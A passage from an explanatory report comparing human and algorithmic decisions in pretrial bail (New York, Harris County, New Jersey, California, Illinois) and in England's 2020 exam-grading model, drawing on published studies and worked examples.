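The finding holds up well under different assumptions about risk. If white defendants' underlying risk is 35%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 52%, rather than the estimated 44%, for the discrimination to disappear. Even with no assumption about the trend beyond judges who release 90% of defendants, the estimated discrimination is between about 4 and 7 points. If the analysis allows each judge's behaviour to drift over time, the central estimates hardly change but become too imprecise to rule out zero. Racially uneven policing would probably make the estimate too low,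 because it makes Black defendants look riskier than they are.

Someone who shares Brian Hedden's view of fairness could accept all of these figures and still reject the word "discrimination". Even an accurate judge who applied the same threshold to everyone would usually show some disparate impact, which economists call statistical discrimination. Hedden would ask whether the judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

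Arnold and colleagues built a more elaborate model to answer that. They estimate that, at the line between release and detention, white defendants had a 65% risk of misconduct and Black defendants had a 58% risk. If so, the judges applied a stricter standard to Black defendants, through either prejudice or mistaken beliefs about their risk. But the model depends on more assumptions than the main estimate, and the 7.4-point gap has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the true gap could plausibly be close to zero.

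### What an algorithm might have done with the same defendants

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked how much better an algorithm could have done than judges in the same city over the same five years. Their data included about 758,000 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model predicted missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but did not use race.

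They then simulated a rule that detains defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the highest. When the rule jailed as many people as the judges did, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The judges did especially badly with the riskiest defendants. They released almost half of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released then missed court.

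The plain version of the rule did not improve racial balance. About 89% of the people judges jailed were Black or Hispanic, compared with about 90% under the rule. Kleinberg and colleagues then required the rule to release every racial group at the same rate. The Black and Hispanic share of those jailed fell to about 82%, matching their share of all defendants, and missed court dates still fell by about 23%. The rule equalized release rates only when required to, but doing so reduced accuracy very little. An algorithm trained on New York's cases without data on race can also discriminate in Arnold and colleagues' sense, by recommending release less often for Black defendants than for white defendants who would behave the same way.

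These gains rest on several assumptions. One concerns the people whom the rule would release but the judges detained, since nobody knows what they would have done if released. For the headline figures, the researchers assumed they would have behaved like released people with similar records, which is the tempting assumption described earlier. As a check, the researchers took the cases of the most lenient judges and used the model to choose which of the released defendants to detain, until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. They knew the outcomes for everyone the model picked, because the lenient judges had released them all. Detaining these people would still have prevented more misconduct than the stricter judges' choices did.

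The comparison also assumes that judges are trying to prevent the outcome the model predicts, which is missed court dates. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent one violent crime, and would then look incompetent by a standard the judge had never adopted. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked at other outcomes, and found that the simulated rule also reduced violent crime. The simulation also assumes that the rule is always followed, whereas judges in real courts can overrule the score.

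Research as a whole gives weaker support for algorithms than this study does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that human and algorithmic prediction are hard to compare and that comparisons have had mixed results. They also point out that courts mostly use simpler tools than the one in the simulation. Researchers often measure such tools by how often they give a higher score to a person who has the predicted outcome than to a person who does not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and studies of six American pretrial tools found values between 64% and 73%. A court that gave up one of these tools might lose much less than the New York simulation suggests.

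The judges also differed in how well they predicted misconduct. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, expect prediction to be difficult even for experienced judges because people generally find it hard to reason about probabilities. Rambachan separately estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a minimum, it does not show that the other 80% predict well.

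### Twenty-one magistrates in Harris County

Both New York studies evaluate decisions by what defendants did afterward. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, treat similar cases alike.

Until a legal settlement in 2019, Harris County used a simple algorithm to set bail for misdemeanours: a written schedule that started at $500 and rose in $500 steps according to the charge and the criminal record. Magistrates followed it in the vast majority of cases, in hearings that lasted a minute or two. Under the settlement, most people accused of misdemeanours are now released without a hearing. Magistrates have discretion over the rest, including people accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while awaiting trial.

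Manchanda and colleagues analysed 22,361 of these hearings, held by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. In each, the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which lets the defendant go on a promise to return, or required a secured bond, which the defendant must pay for before release. Magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of the hearings. They had no risk score in the data the paper describes, but they did have a recommendation from the county's pretrial staff.

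For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees that reproduced the rulings. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger, or has more than one previous warrant. Several trees often fit a magistrate about equally well, so the researchers kept every tree that came within 1% of the best one. About 18% of rulings contradicted every tree for the magistrate who made them. The researchers set these rulings aside and fitted a new tree to the rest, with at most five questions before any answer. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining rulings.

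That figure overstates how closely the magistrates followed rules, because the researchers had already removed the rulings that no tree could predict. Before they removed those rulings, the best tree matched 78% of the median magistrate's rulings and only 61% of the least predictable magistrate's. Even so, a few recorded facts account for most rulings by most magistrates.

The magistrates' rulings followed different patterns. Age helped predict the rulings of all 21, and the number of previous warrants helped for 19. For 12 of them, the 15 most useful predictors included whether the defendant was Black. This doesn't prove that those magistrates took race into account, since race can be correlated with facts missing from the data. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for one pair of magistrates predicted opposite rulings 94% of the time.

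To measure consistency, Manchanda and colleagues compared a case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. The rulings matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both cases, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

The researchers describe 55% as close to random guessing, which is true only if the matched cases were evenly split between the two kinds of bond. Magistrates refused a personal bond in more than four-fifths of all cases, so two rulings picked at random from the whole set would agree about 71% of the time. The study does not report whether the matched cases were evenly split. The difference between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number alone.

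Part of that difference may come from the method. The researchers removed the rulings that broke each magistrate's own pattern, which probably raised the 76%. Harris County's magistrates also saw slightly different kinds of cases. A program given only the facts of a case could guess which magistrate had decided it about 13% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. New York's rotation of judges gives a cleaner comparison, and judges there also differed widely in how many defendants they released and in the size of their racial gaps. Differences between cases are unlikely to explain all of that variation.

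### What discretion adds and what it costs

The best evidence for discretion comes from the rulings that no decision tree could explain. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of them and found a reason for every one. Some were recording errors, such as a form with the boxes for both kinds of bond ticked. Others depended on events outside the county. For example, a magistrate released one defendant after accepting that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

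In other rulings, the reason was a detail the database had no field for. Two men with similar recorded details faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate gave a personal bond only to the first man. Software given only the recorded charge and criminal history could not have distinguished the two cases.

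This evidence is limited because the researchers relied on the magistrates' own explanations. People who must give reasons will usually come up with some, and the researchers had no data on what the defendants did next, so they could not test whether the reasons were good.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested something like this in New York. They built a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. Following its predictions produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. So whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, which could be a defendant's manner in the courtroom or the judge's mood, made their decisions worse on average. Responding to details outside the record does harm over thousands of cases, even though such a detail can be decisive in one case, like the injured child in Houston.

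Unrecorded details are also a poor explanation for disagreement between magistrates. They should make cases that look similar on record differ whether or not the same magistrate decides both. If these details fully explained the disagreement, the two agreement rates in Harris County would be about the same.

Because of this inconsistency, a defendant's release depends partly on which judge is sitting that day. Harris County's old bail schedule was harsh on people without money, but anyone could read it, and one group of plaintiffs successfully challenged it in court. A magistrate's personal formula is much harder to challenge, because discovering that it exists takes a statistical analysis of thousands of cases.

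Human decisions can be corrected, however. In New York, judges with large racial gaps in their earlier cases tended to have large gaps in their later ones, so a court could identify them. Arnold and colleagues simulated giving judges targets for how many defendants of each race to release. Applying the targets only to the fifth of judges with the largest estimated gaps cut the overall gap by 36%, and applying them to all judges almost eliminated it. Arnold and colleagues leave aside whether such targets would be legal. Courts would also need to measure judges' decisions in a way that organisations usually apply to software and seldom to people.

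### The balance that New York's judges struck

Estimates of the underlying risks allow us to draw up the same table for New York's judges as for COMPAS. The figures below combine Arnold and colleagues' main risk estimates with the raw release and misconduct rates. They are approximate because they leave out the adjustment for court and time.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
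| Underlying risk of misconduct | 44% | 35% |
| Detained | 31% | 23% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 53% | 59% |
| Predictive value of detention | 67% | 61% |

Both error rates differ in the same direction as in ProPublica's figures for Broward County, but the gaps are smaller. As with COMPAS, the predictive value is slightly higher for Black defendants, so a defender of the judges could make Northpointe's argument. With the straight-line estimates of risk, the gap in false positive rates doubles to about 8 points and the predictive values are nearly equal, at 55% and 58%.

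The risk at which judges start detaining defendants also implies how bad they consider a wrongful detention relative to a wrongful release, because the best threshold depends on how those harms compare. A threshold of 65% for white defendants means treating a wrongful detention as about 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful release. The 58% threshold for Black defendants means treating it as only about 1.4 times as bad. Few judges would defend that difference, and it may not reflect their values, because judges who wrongly believed that Black defendants were riskier than they are would produce the same numbers.

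As with software, correcting the difference would force a choice between equal thresholds and equal release rates for defendants who would behave the same way. In Arnold and colleagues' model, releasing more Black defendants until the thresholds match reverses the gap in release rates, leaving white defendants 4.2 points less likely to be released than Black defendants who would behave the same way. Matching the thresholds by detaining more white defendants brings the gap close to zero but jails more people. Eliminating the gap directly leaves the thresholds unequal. When two groups differ in risk, or judges can assess one group's risk more accurately, decisions generally cannot meet both standards.

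Nobody made that choice for New York City as a whole. The law specified which risk judges should consider, but not how high it had to be to justify detention, or how many unnecessary detentions were acceptable to prevent one missed court date. Harris County's settlement requires "clear and convincing" evidence of danger or flight before a magistrate can impose a secured bond, but it also gives no number. Each judge settled the question alone, mostly without knowing how the others had settled it, so New York's overall trade-off was the combined result of 268 judges' separate decisions. About 87% of those judges had a gap in their decisions that disadvantaged Black defendants, and its size varied widely between judges.

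## California, New Jersey and Illinois: three ways to change bail

The New York studies classified every defendant as released or detained. In most American courts, judges often decide between the two indirectly, by setting a price for release. During the 2010s reformers campaigned to abolish money bail, and many of them expected a risk score to replace it. New Jersey adopted a score in 2017 and largely stopped using money bail. California's legislature passed a similar law, but voters rejected it, so the state kept money bail. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023 without making release depend on a score.

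### Money bail as a decision rule

Money bail is a sum that defendants deposit to leave jail before trial and get back if they come to court. Those who can't raise it can pay a bail bond company a smaller, nonrefundable fee to guarantee the full amount. Those who can't afford the fee stay in jail. Supporters argue that people return to court when they have money at stake. The bail industry has long warned that without money bail, defendants would skip hearings and commit new crimes, according to Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?*.

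Under money bail, a defendant's release depends on whether they can pay as well as on their risk. Suppose a judge sets bail at $2,500 for two people who each have a 10% chance of missing court. The one with savings goes home that day, while the other stays in jail, with a 90% chance that the detention was unnecessary. A third defendant has a 60% chance of missing court and a bail of $50,000, but goes home because a relative can pay. This can happen even if the judge estimated all three risks correctly. As a result, most of the people wrongly detained are poor, and the people wrongly released are those who could pay.

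On one day in October 2012, 1,547 people, or 12% of everyone in New Jersey's county jails, were there because they could not post bail of $2,500 or less, according to New Jersey Courts, the state judiciary. People accused of violent crimes could be released if they had enough money for bail.

### New Jersey: a score that advises the judge

In January 2017 New Jersey began using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk-scoring tool developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. The software uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It also flags some defendants as having an elevated risk of violence.

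Officials use the score at two stages. When police bring a charge, a preliminary version helps officials choose between a summons, which lets the person go home, and a warrant, which sends the person to jail. A judge then uses the full score to decide whether to release those in jail, almost always within 48 hours. If the prosecutor asks for detention until trial, a hearing usually follows within a week, and both sides can argue about what the score means. The same reform set deadlines for bringing cases to trial and let judges detain dangerous defendants without offering bail.

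The table combines figures from Law360 and New Jersey Courts. An indictable charge is roughly what other states call a felony.

| | Before the reform | First two years | Pandemic years | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court appearance rate | 92.7% (2014) | 89.4% (2017) | over 97% (2020) | over 90% (2023) |
| Released defendants who faced a new indictable charge | 12.7% (2014) | 13.7% (2017) | 20.7% (2021) | 17.6% (2023) |
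| Black share of the jail population | 54% (2012) | 54% (2018) | 60% (2021) | 56% (2024) |

New Jersey's jails held 6,000 fewer people awaiting trial in October 2018 than six years earlier, according to Insider NJ's *ACLU-NJ Responds to Release of 2018 Criminal Justice Reform Full-Year Report*. Some of that fall may have happened before the reform, because the comparison starts more than four years before it. The change in small bails is easier to connect to the new law. In every yearly count since 2020, fewer than 100 people were held on bail of $2,500 or less.

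The bail industry's prediction was mostly wrong. Appearance rates fell by about three percentage points, and the rate of new indictable charges rose by one point. The later jump in new charges is harder to interpret. Courts stopped holding jury trials during the pandemic, and by 2021 the average case took 346 days, which gave released people more time to be arrested again. New expungement laws also removed many minor cases from the records, and the people in those cases were less likely to be rearrested. Both changes raised the measured rate, but New Jersey Courts could not determine how much expungement contributed.

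If New Jersey's jails held 6,000 fewer people and the Black share stayed at 54%, they held roughly 3,200 fewer Black people. But detention fell by about the same proportion for everyone else, so Black people, who are 15% of the state's population, remained overrepresented in jail to about the same degree. Much of the disparity arises before a judge sees anyone. Between 2020 and 2023, Black defendants received about 45% of all criminal complaints and between 52% and 54% of the warrants that send people to jail.

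People whom the PSA wrongly flags can be detained before trial. Of the defendants released in 2023, 11% of those with the lowest score for new crime faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 66% of those with the highest. The violence flag is a much less reliable guide to what any one person will do. Only 20% of the flagged people whom judges released anyway faced a new violent charge. The judiciary's accuracy figures don't separate defendants by race, so they don't show whether the flag is wrong more often for one group.

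### The objections to risk tools, and the reply

By 2018 many opponents of money bail also opposed its most likely replacement, risk assessment tools. That July, more than 100 organisations signed a joint statement of civil rights concerns about the tools, Route Fifty reported in *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018). Vanita Gupta, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argued that arrest data may reveal more about police and prosecutors than about the people arrested. Her organisation's *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for ending secured money bail and releasing most accused people without a risk score, with detention as a last resort after a thorough adversarial hearing.

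The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had spent years encouraging courts to adopt risk tools, reversed its position in February 2020. "We were wrong", it wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020). Some places that followed its advice had released many more people and others had not, a difference it attributed to whether local officials were committed to jailing fewer people. Racial disparities persisted in both groups.

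The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* followed in November 2020 with more technical objections. It objects that bail exists to stop people from fleeing, but the tools predict any missed court date, including one missed because a bus didn't come. Only 3% of people released on felony charges fail to appear and are still missing a year later. It also objects that the tools are not accurate enough. The PSA scores about 64% for missed court dates on the ranking test, where guessing scores 50%. The institute also cites a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City. Among those who were not rearrested, a hypothetical tool would have classified 23% of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 10% of white defendants.

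*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) is the strongest reply, and it began as an open letter that 19 other scholars endorsed. Desmarais and colleagues point out that bail law in most states requires judges to consider the charge, the criminal record and past missed hearings. A judge without a tool still assesses risk from the same biased records, often in a few minutes and with no published weights. To show that a tool makes disparities worse, a critic has to compare decisions made with and without it. Desmarais and colleagues find little sign of harm in the studies that do this, and several of those studies report more releases. They add that a formula is easier to repair than a judge's habits.

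That reply answers the complaint about biased data well, but it is a weaker defence of any particular tool. The hypothetical New York tool had a gap in false positive rates of 13 percentage points, while the previous section's estimates for the city's judges were between 4 and 8 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies count different outcomes.

The institute and Desmarais and colleagues agree that the law should allow detention only for a narrow set of serious charges, after a proper hearing. They disagree about whether the judge at that hearing should see a score. They also judge the tools by different standards. Desmarais and colleagues stress that release rates rise when judges actually use the scores, and they blame disappointing results on judges who will not release people whatever the score. The institute thinks that adding a score achieves little if the reform depends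 on judges already wanting to release people.

### California: voters reject the score and keep the money

California's Senate Bill 10, signed in 2018, would have ended money bail. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone home automatically. JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020) describes how a risk tool would have sorted the rest into three categories. Low-risk people would have been released, high-risk people would have stayed in jail, and local court rules would have governed the middle category. KQED explained that judges would have made the final decision.

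The law never took effect. The bail industry gathered enough signatures to put it on hold until a referendum, Proposition 25, in November 2020. Topo Padilla, president of the Golden State Bail Agents Association, told Capital & Main that the law would "eliminate the bail industry completely". Most law enforcement groups also campaigned against it.

Several organisations that had fought the bail industry for years also opposed the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California called the risk tools "racially and socioeconomically biased", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020). The president of the state's NAACP conference signed the official ballot argument for a "no" vote. Late amendments had increased judges' power to detain people before trial, which drove away many early supporters, according to SPUR, a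 Californian policy organisation. Human Rights Watch (2020) opposed both the risk tools and "nearly unlimited judicial discretion to incarcerate". These groups thought the bill gave too much power to both judges and risk tools.

Voters rejected the law by 55% to 45%, according to JURIST. Its supporters had relied on an estimate by the Public Policy Institute of California, reported by Capital & Main, that the law would change the release of about 145,600 people, a quarter of those booked into jail. About 142,500 of them were accused of misdemeanours and would have gone home earlier without needing a risk assessment. Nearly all the earlier releases that voters rejected therefore had little to do with the algorithm that dominated the debate.

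The vote left California's courts with both money bail and risk-assessment algorithms. In the month of the referendum, the Pretrial Justice Institute counted 18 Californian counties using Virginia's risk tool, 17 using Ohio's and four using COMPAS. The Judicial Council of California was already running a pilot programme in which courts eventually assessed 422,151 people.

The courts then made some of the changes the legislature had attempted. In 2021 the California Supreme Court held in *In re Humphrey* that courts generally cannot jail someone solely for being unable to afford bail. Its unanimous decision in *In re Kowalczyk*, on 30 April 2026, went further, requiring bail to be "reasonably attainable" unless the charge is capital, or is serious and the person poses a threat of violence (California Courts Newsroom, *Bail must be ‘reasonably attainable’ for nonviolent offenders, California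 Supreme Court rules*, 2026).

The Bail Project's *The Kowalczyk Ruling Is a Warning to Courts* describes how Gerald Kowalczyk, who was homeless, bought a $7 cheeseburger with credit cards he had found on the ground. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that he had more than 60 earlier convictions and that the state's risk tool put him in its highest category. A judge set bail at $75,000, refused to lower it and then withdrew it altogether. Kowalczyk spent six months in jail. The score may well have correctly predicted that he would break the conditions of release. Under the new ruling, neither a high score nor being unable to afford bail is enough to detain a person on a charge like his.

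This change reduces some errors and shifts the harm from others. Fewer people will sit in jail because they are poor, but shopkeepers and others who suffer repeated minor crime will bear more of the harm when released people offend again. Three weeks after the decision, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office (2026) said that many of its clients were still in custody unlawfully. Reformers who had hoped for something better than Senate Bill 10 waited more than five years before a court provided it.

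### Illinois: a hearing in place of a price

Illinois came closest to the alternative that opponents of risk tools had proposed. Its Pretrial Fairness Act took effect on 18 September 2023 and made it the first state to abolish money bail completely. For less serious charges, judges can impose conditions but cannot order detention at the outset. For eligible charges, including robbery, domestic battery and illegal gun possession, the prosecutor can petition for detention but must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee and that no milder condition would be enough. Judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, still see a PSA score, but it doesn't determine the outcome.

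Researchers at Loyola University Chicago have followed the law from the start. In the first year, jail populations fell by 14% in Cook and other urban counties and by 25% in rural ones, then rose again. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the jail population was still lower than before the law statewide, but higher in Cook, Lake and Kane counties. The total number of people in jail or under supervision before trial rose by 17%. Olson and colleagues attribute much of this growth to a new state agency that offers supervision in counties that previously had none.

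The fall was modest partly because money bail had detained fewer people than many assumed. Most people, including many with serious charges, quickly paid their way out of jail, according to Loyola research described in Southwest Regional Publishing's *Contextualizing cash bail's end*. Another possible reason is that the high standard of proof applies only to the first decision. A released person who misses a required hearing can get up to 30 days in jail, and courts can revoke release on much less evidence than an initial detention requires.

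Loyola's David Olson said in April 2026 that statewide figures for missed court dates hadn't changed significantly, according to WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026). Cook County had tried a milder reform in 2017, lowering bail amounts. The share of felony defendants released then rose from 77% to 81%, missed court dates rose from 17% to 20%, and new criminal activity stayed at about 17%, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice*.

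The evidence on crime is weaker. Crime fell in the law's first year, but Griffin (2024), in *Front & Center #7*, cautions that it might have fallen further under the old system. Tabor and Kapoor (2026), in *Three things to know three years later*, written for the think tank Illinois Policy, point to a rise in new charges in Cook County while crime was falling nationally. But a rise in charges can reflect a change in prosecutors' practices, and Cook County's prosecutor had begun letting police file felony gun charges without a prosecutor's prior approval.

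Eileen O'Neill Burke also introduced a stricter detention policy when she became Cook County State's Attorney, although the law had not changed. The county's jail population grew by 26% between January 2024 and June 2025. Griffin (2025), in *Front & Center Newsletter #11*, thinks her policy probably contributed, along with the closure of the sheriff's electronic monitoring programme. In effect, an elected official had lowered the threshold for seeking detention, and there was no number that anyone outside her office could check.

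This system's errors harm people whom a judge considers dangerous. In spring 2025 the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026), which campaigned for the law, sent volunteers to watch 167 detention hearings in Chicago. About 75% of the defendants were Black, compared with fewer than 31% of county residents, according to WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026). Judges ordered detention in 74% of the hearings. Of the 51 defendants with low PSA scores, 41 went to jail or onto electronic monitoring. Campaigners had feared that the scores would keep people in jail, but in these cases the scores supported release and the judges mostly disregarded them.

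The volunteers worked for an organisation with a clear position, and they saw only cases in which a prosecutor had already asked for detention. The racial figures therefore show whom prosecutors tried to jail, not whether judges treated similar defendants differently. A low score is also weak evidence that a detention was wrong, because the legal test is danger and the score mostly reflects the defendant's record. The chief judge's office replied that the law sets no quota for releases and that judges were using their discretion to address specific risks. But about two-thirds of the hearings involved gun possession, and the network found that nearly a third of such cases end in dismissal or acquittal.

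The law has survived attempts to reverse it. A state bill to restore cash bail, Illinois General Assembly's *HB1404* (2025), was introduced in January 2025. That August, a presidential executive order called for a review of federal funding for places that had eliminated cash bail for crimes posing a clear threat to public safety. Illinois still had no money bail in September 2026, when the Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) reported that statewide pretrial jailing remained below its 2023 level.

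### Why the three states cannot be ranked

New Jersey's jail population has stayed below its 2012 level, while Cook County's rose above its pre-reform level within two years of the reform. This doesn't show that a score works better than a hearing, because New Jersey introduced its score together with new detention powers and trial deadlines. In a 2023 review, New Jersey Courts credited these "interlocking reforms" jointly, and nobody knows what the other changes would have achieved without the PSA. The states also began with different jail populations, and the pandemic interrupted New Jersey's reform in its fourth year but ended before Illinois's began.

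Differences within a state can be as large as those between states. In the first year of the Illinois law, prosecutors sought detention in 15% of eligible cases in one county and 95% in another. Olson describes a single state policy that each of the 102 counties applies differently. A fairer test of risk scores would give them to some judges but not others under the same law, then compare the results.

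Even that test would face the selective labels problem, and Illinois has not yet published much simpler figures. The Pretrial Fairness Act requires the state to collect and release data on detention so the public can monitor how courts apply the law. The Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice's *Accessing Pretrial Freedom* reports that the data were still unavailable more than four years after the deadline. In June 2026, campaigners sued to get them.

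## England's 2020 exam grades: an algorithm withdrawn and teachers' judgements restored

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Pupils still needed grades, because universities select 18-year-olds largely on their A levels and 16-year-olds need GCSEs to go on to sixth form, college or work. Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed a statistical model that helped produce 718,276 A-level grades. Four days after pupils received these grades, Ofqual announced that it would replace them with teachers' grades wherever the teachers' were higher.

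Unlike a court that drops a risk score, English schools couldn't return to their earlier method when the algorithm was withdrawn, because exams had been cancelled. The algorithm and the teachers' grades were both emergency substitutes for exams, so the teachers' grades need as much scrutiny as the algorithm.

### What teachers sent in

For each subject, schools submitted the grade that each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils within each grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why it wanted both. People are better at comparing two pupils than at comparing each with an abstract standard. A teacher who puts every pupil one grade too high gets every grade wrong but may still rank the pupils correctly.

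In the research that Ofqual reviewed, about half of teachers' predictions were correct, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Predicted and actual grades had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85, which Ofqual took as evidence that teachers rank their own classes well. The correlation may overstate how well they do this. If it pools many schools, it could be high partly because teachers at strong schools predict higher grades than teachers at weak ones.

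The government had also told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. The teachers' grades would have broken that rule. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a "good day", although they knew some pupils have a bad one.

### How the model set a school's grades

Ofqual tested 11 models on past results and chose one that relied heavily on each school's record. For A levels it worked like this:

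1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, and calculate the share of pupils who reached each grade or better.
2. Sort pupils nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE grade, and calculate how often each band reaches each A-level grade. In Ofqual's example, 36.1% of the top band get an A*, the highest grade, compared with 0.5% of the fifth band.
3. Use those national figures to predict results for the school's earlier classes and for this year's class. The difference shows how much stronger or weaker this year's class is.
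4. Add the difference to the school's past results, but shrink it if some pupils' GCSE records are missing.
5. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
6. Shift the grade boundaries nationally so that each subject's totals match a national prediction.

For any grade, steps 1 to 4 amount to:

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's past pupils who reached that grade or better, *p* is the predicted share for those past pupils, *q* is the predicted share for this year's class, and *r* is the proportion of pupils with GCSE records. In Ofqual's example school, 42.7% of past pupils got a B or better. The predicted shares were 38.3% for those pupils and 43.7% for this year's class, and *r* was 0.89. The school could therefore give a B or better to 47.5% of its 35 pupils, which meant the top 17.

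This calculation did not use the grades that teachers had chosen. In a class of normal size, the model set the number of each grade available, and pupils received those grades in the order of their teachers' ranking.

### A pupil at the top of her class

Leah, an invented pupil, is taking A-level biology in a class of 20. Her teachers rank her first and give her an A*. The school has entered 60 pupils for the subject over the past three years, of whom 20% got a B and none did better. All 60 were in the fifth GCSE band. Leah's 19 classmates are also in that band, but Leah is in the top one. No pupil's records are missing.

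With Ofqual's example figures, the predicted share of A* grades is 0.5% for the earlier classes and 2.3% for Leah's class. The school's past share is zero, so its new share is the difference, 1.8%. One pupil is 5% of the class, and the model awards a grade to the top pupil only if the share reaches half a pupil, or 2.5%, so Leah misses the A*. For an A or better, the two predictions are 6.7% and 10.3%, so the school's share is 3.6%, which is enough for Leah to get an A. The final national step would give her an A* only if it lowered the boundary by about two-fifths of a grade.

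A larger class wouldn't have helped Leah, because replacing a fifth-band pupil with a top-band one adds about a third of an A* to the prediction whatever the class size, and an A* requires half. Either one more top-band classmate or a single A* among the school's 60 earlier pupils would have got her the A*.

If Leah had been in the second-highest GCSE band and had improved a great deal since she was 16, the school's share of As would be 1.9%, and she would get a B, two grades below her teachers' judgement.

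### The exception for small classes

A few past results don't reliably predict a new pupil's grade, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured class size with the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the earlier years, an average that is closer to the smaller number. If the result was below 5, pupils kept their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone set the school's grades, and between the two Ofqual blended them. The result for Leah's class is 30. If she had taken Latin in a class with three pupils this year and nine over the previous three years, the result would have been 4.5 and she would have kept her A*.

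About 72% of the schools entering pupils for Latin had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 8% for biology. The share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.2 points above it in biology.

Ofqual had expected this. It considered lowering everyone else's grades to keep the national totals steady, but decided against it because doing so would have penalised pupils in large classes for the generosity shown to small ones. It chose this trade-off and explained it, although the full explanation came out only on results day.

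### Whose grades fell

The figures for England show how far the model pulled results back towards those of 2019:

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or better | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C or better | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

The model lowered 39% of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of the final calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. The model could also lower a pupil's grades in several subjects. FE News (2021) reports Ofqual's later finding that 10% of candidates received calculated grades three or more grades below their teachers' grades. This is probably a total across each candidate's subjects, because only 0.2%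 of individual A-level grades fell that far.

The share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives, and only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes are more common in the independent sector, so more of its pupils kept their teachers' grades. But independent schools also started with a much higher share of top grades, so their proportional rise was 11%, close to the 10% at comprehensives. The rise at colleges was only between 1% and 2%, which gives them a clearer complaint than comprehensives.

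According to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the cuts at A and A* were larger for better-off pupils, while the cuts at lower grades were larger for poorer ones. In *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020) compared results by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, free school meals and deprivation with those of 2018 and 2019. They found no evidence that the model was systematically biased against any disadvantaged group. The model preserved the existing gaps between groups more closely than the teachers' grades did.

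The analysis shows that the model did not widen the old gaps, as one would expect of a model built to reproduce past results, but it does not show that those gaps were fair. It also lacked background data for around 40% of A-level entries from independent schools and colleges, the two sectors whose changes in results differed most.

Group averages are also bad at detecting cases like Leah's. If the model lowers the grade of a brilliant pupil at a weak school and raises the grade of a struggling pupil at a strong one, the averages for girls or for poorer pupils may hardly change. Nobody can count these errors for 2020, because nobody sat the exams. This is an extreme case of the selective labels problem, because the outcome is missing for everyone.

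The nearest substitute is Ofqual's test on 2019 data. The model predicted the exact grade for 68% of entries in history, 61% in mathematics and 50% in French. The test assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly, so the model was probably less accurate in 2020, at least in large classes.

### Four days in August

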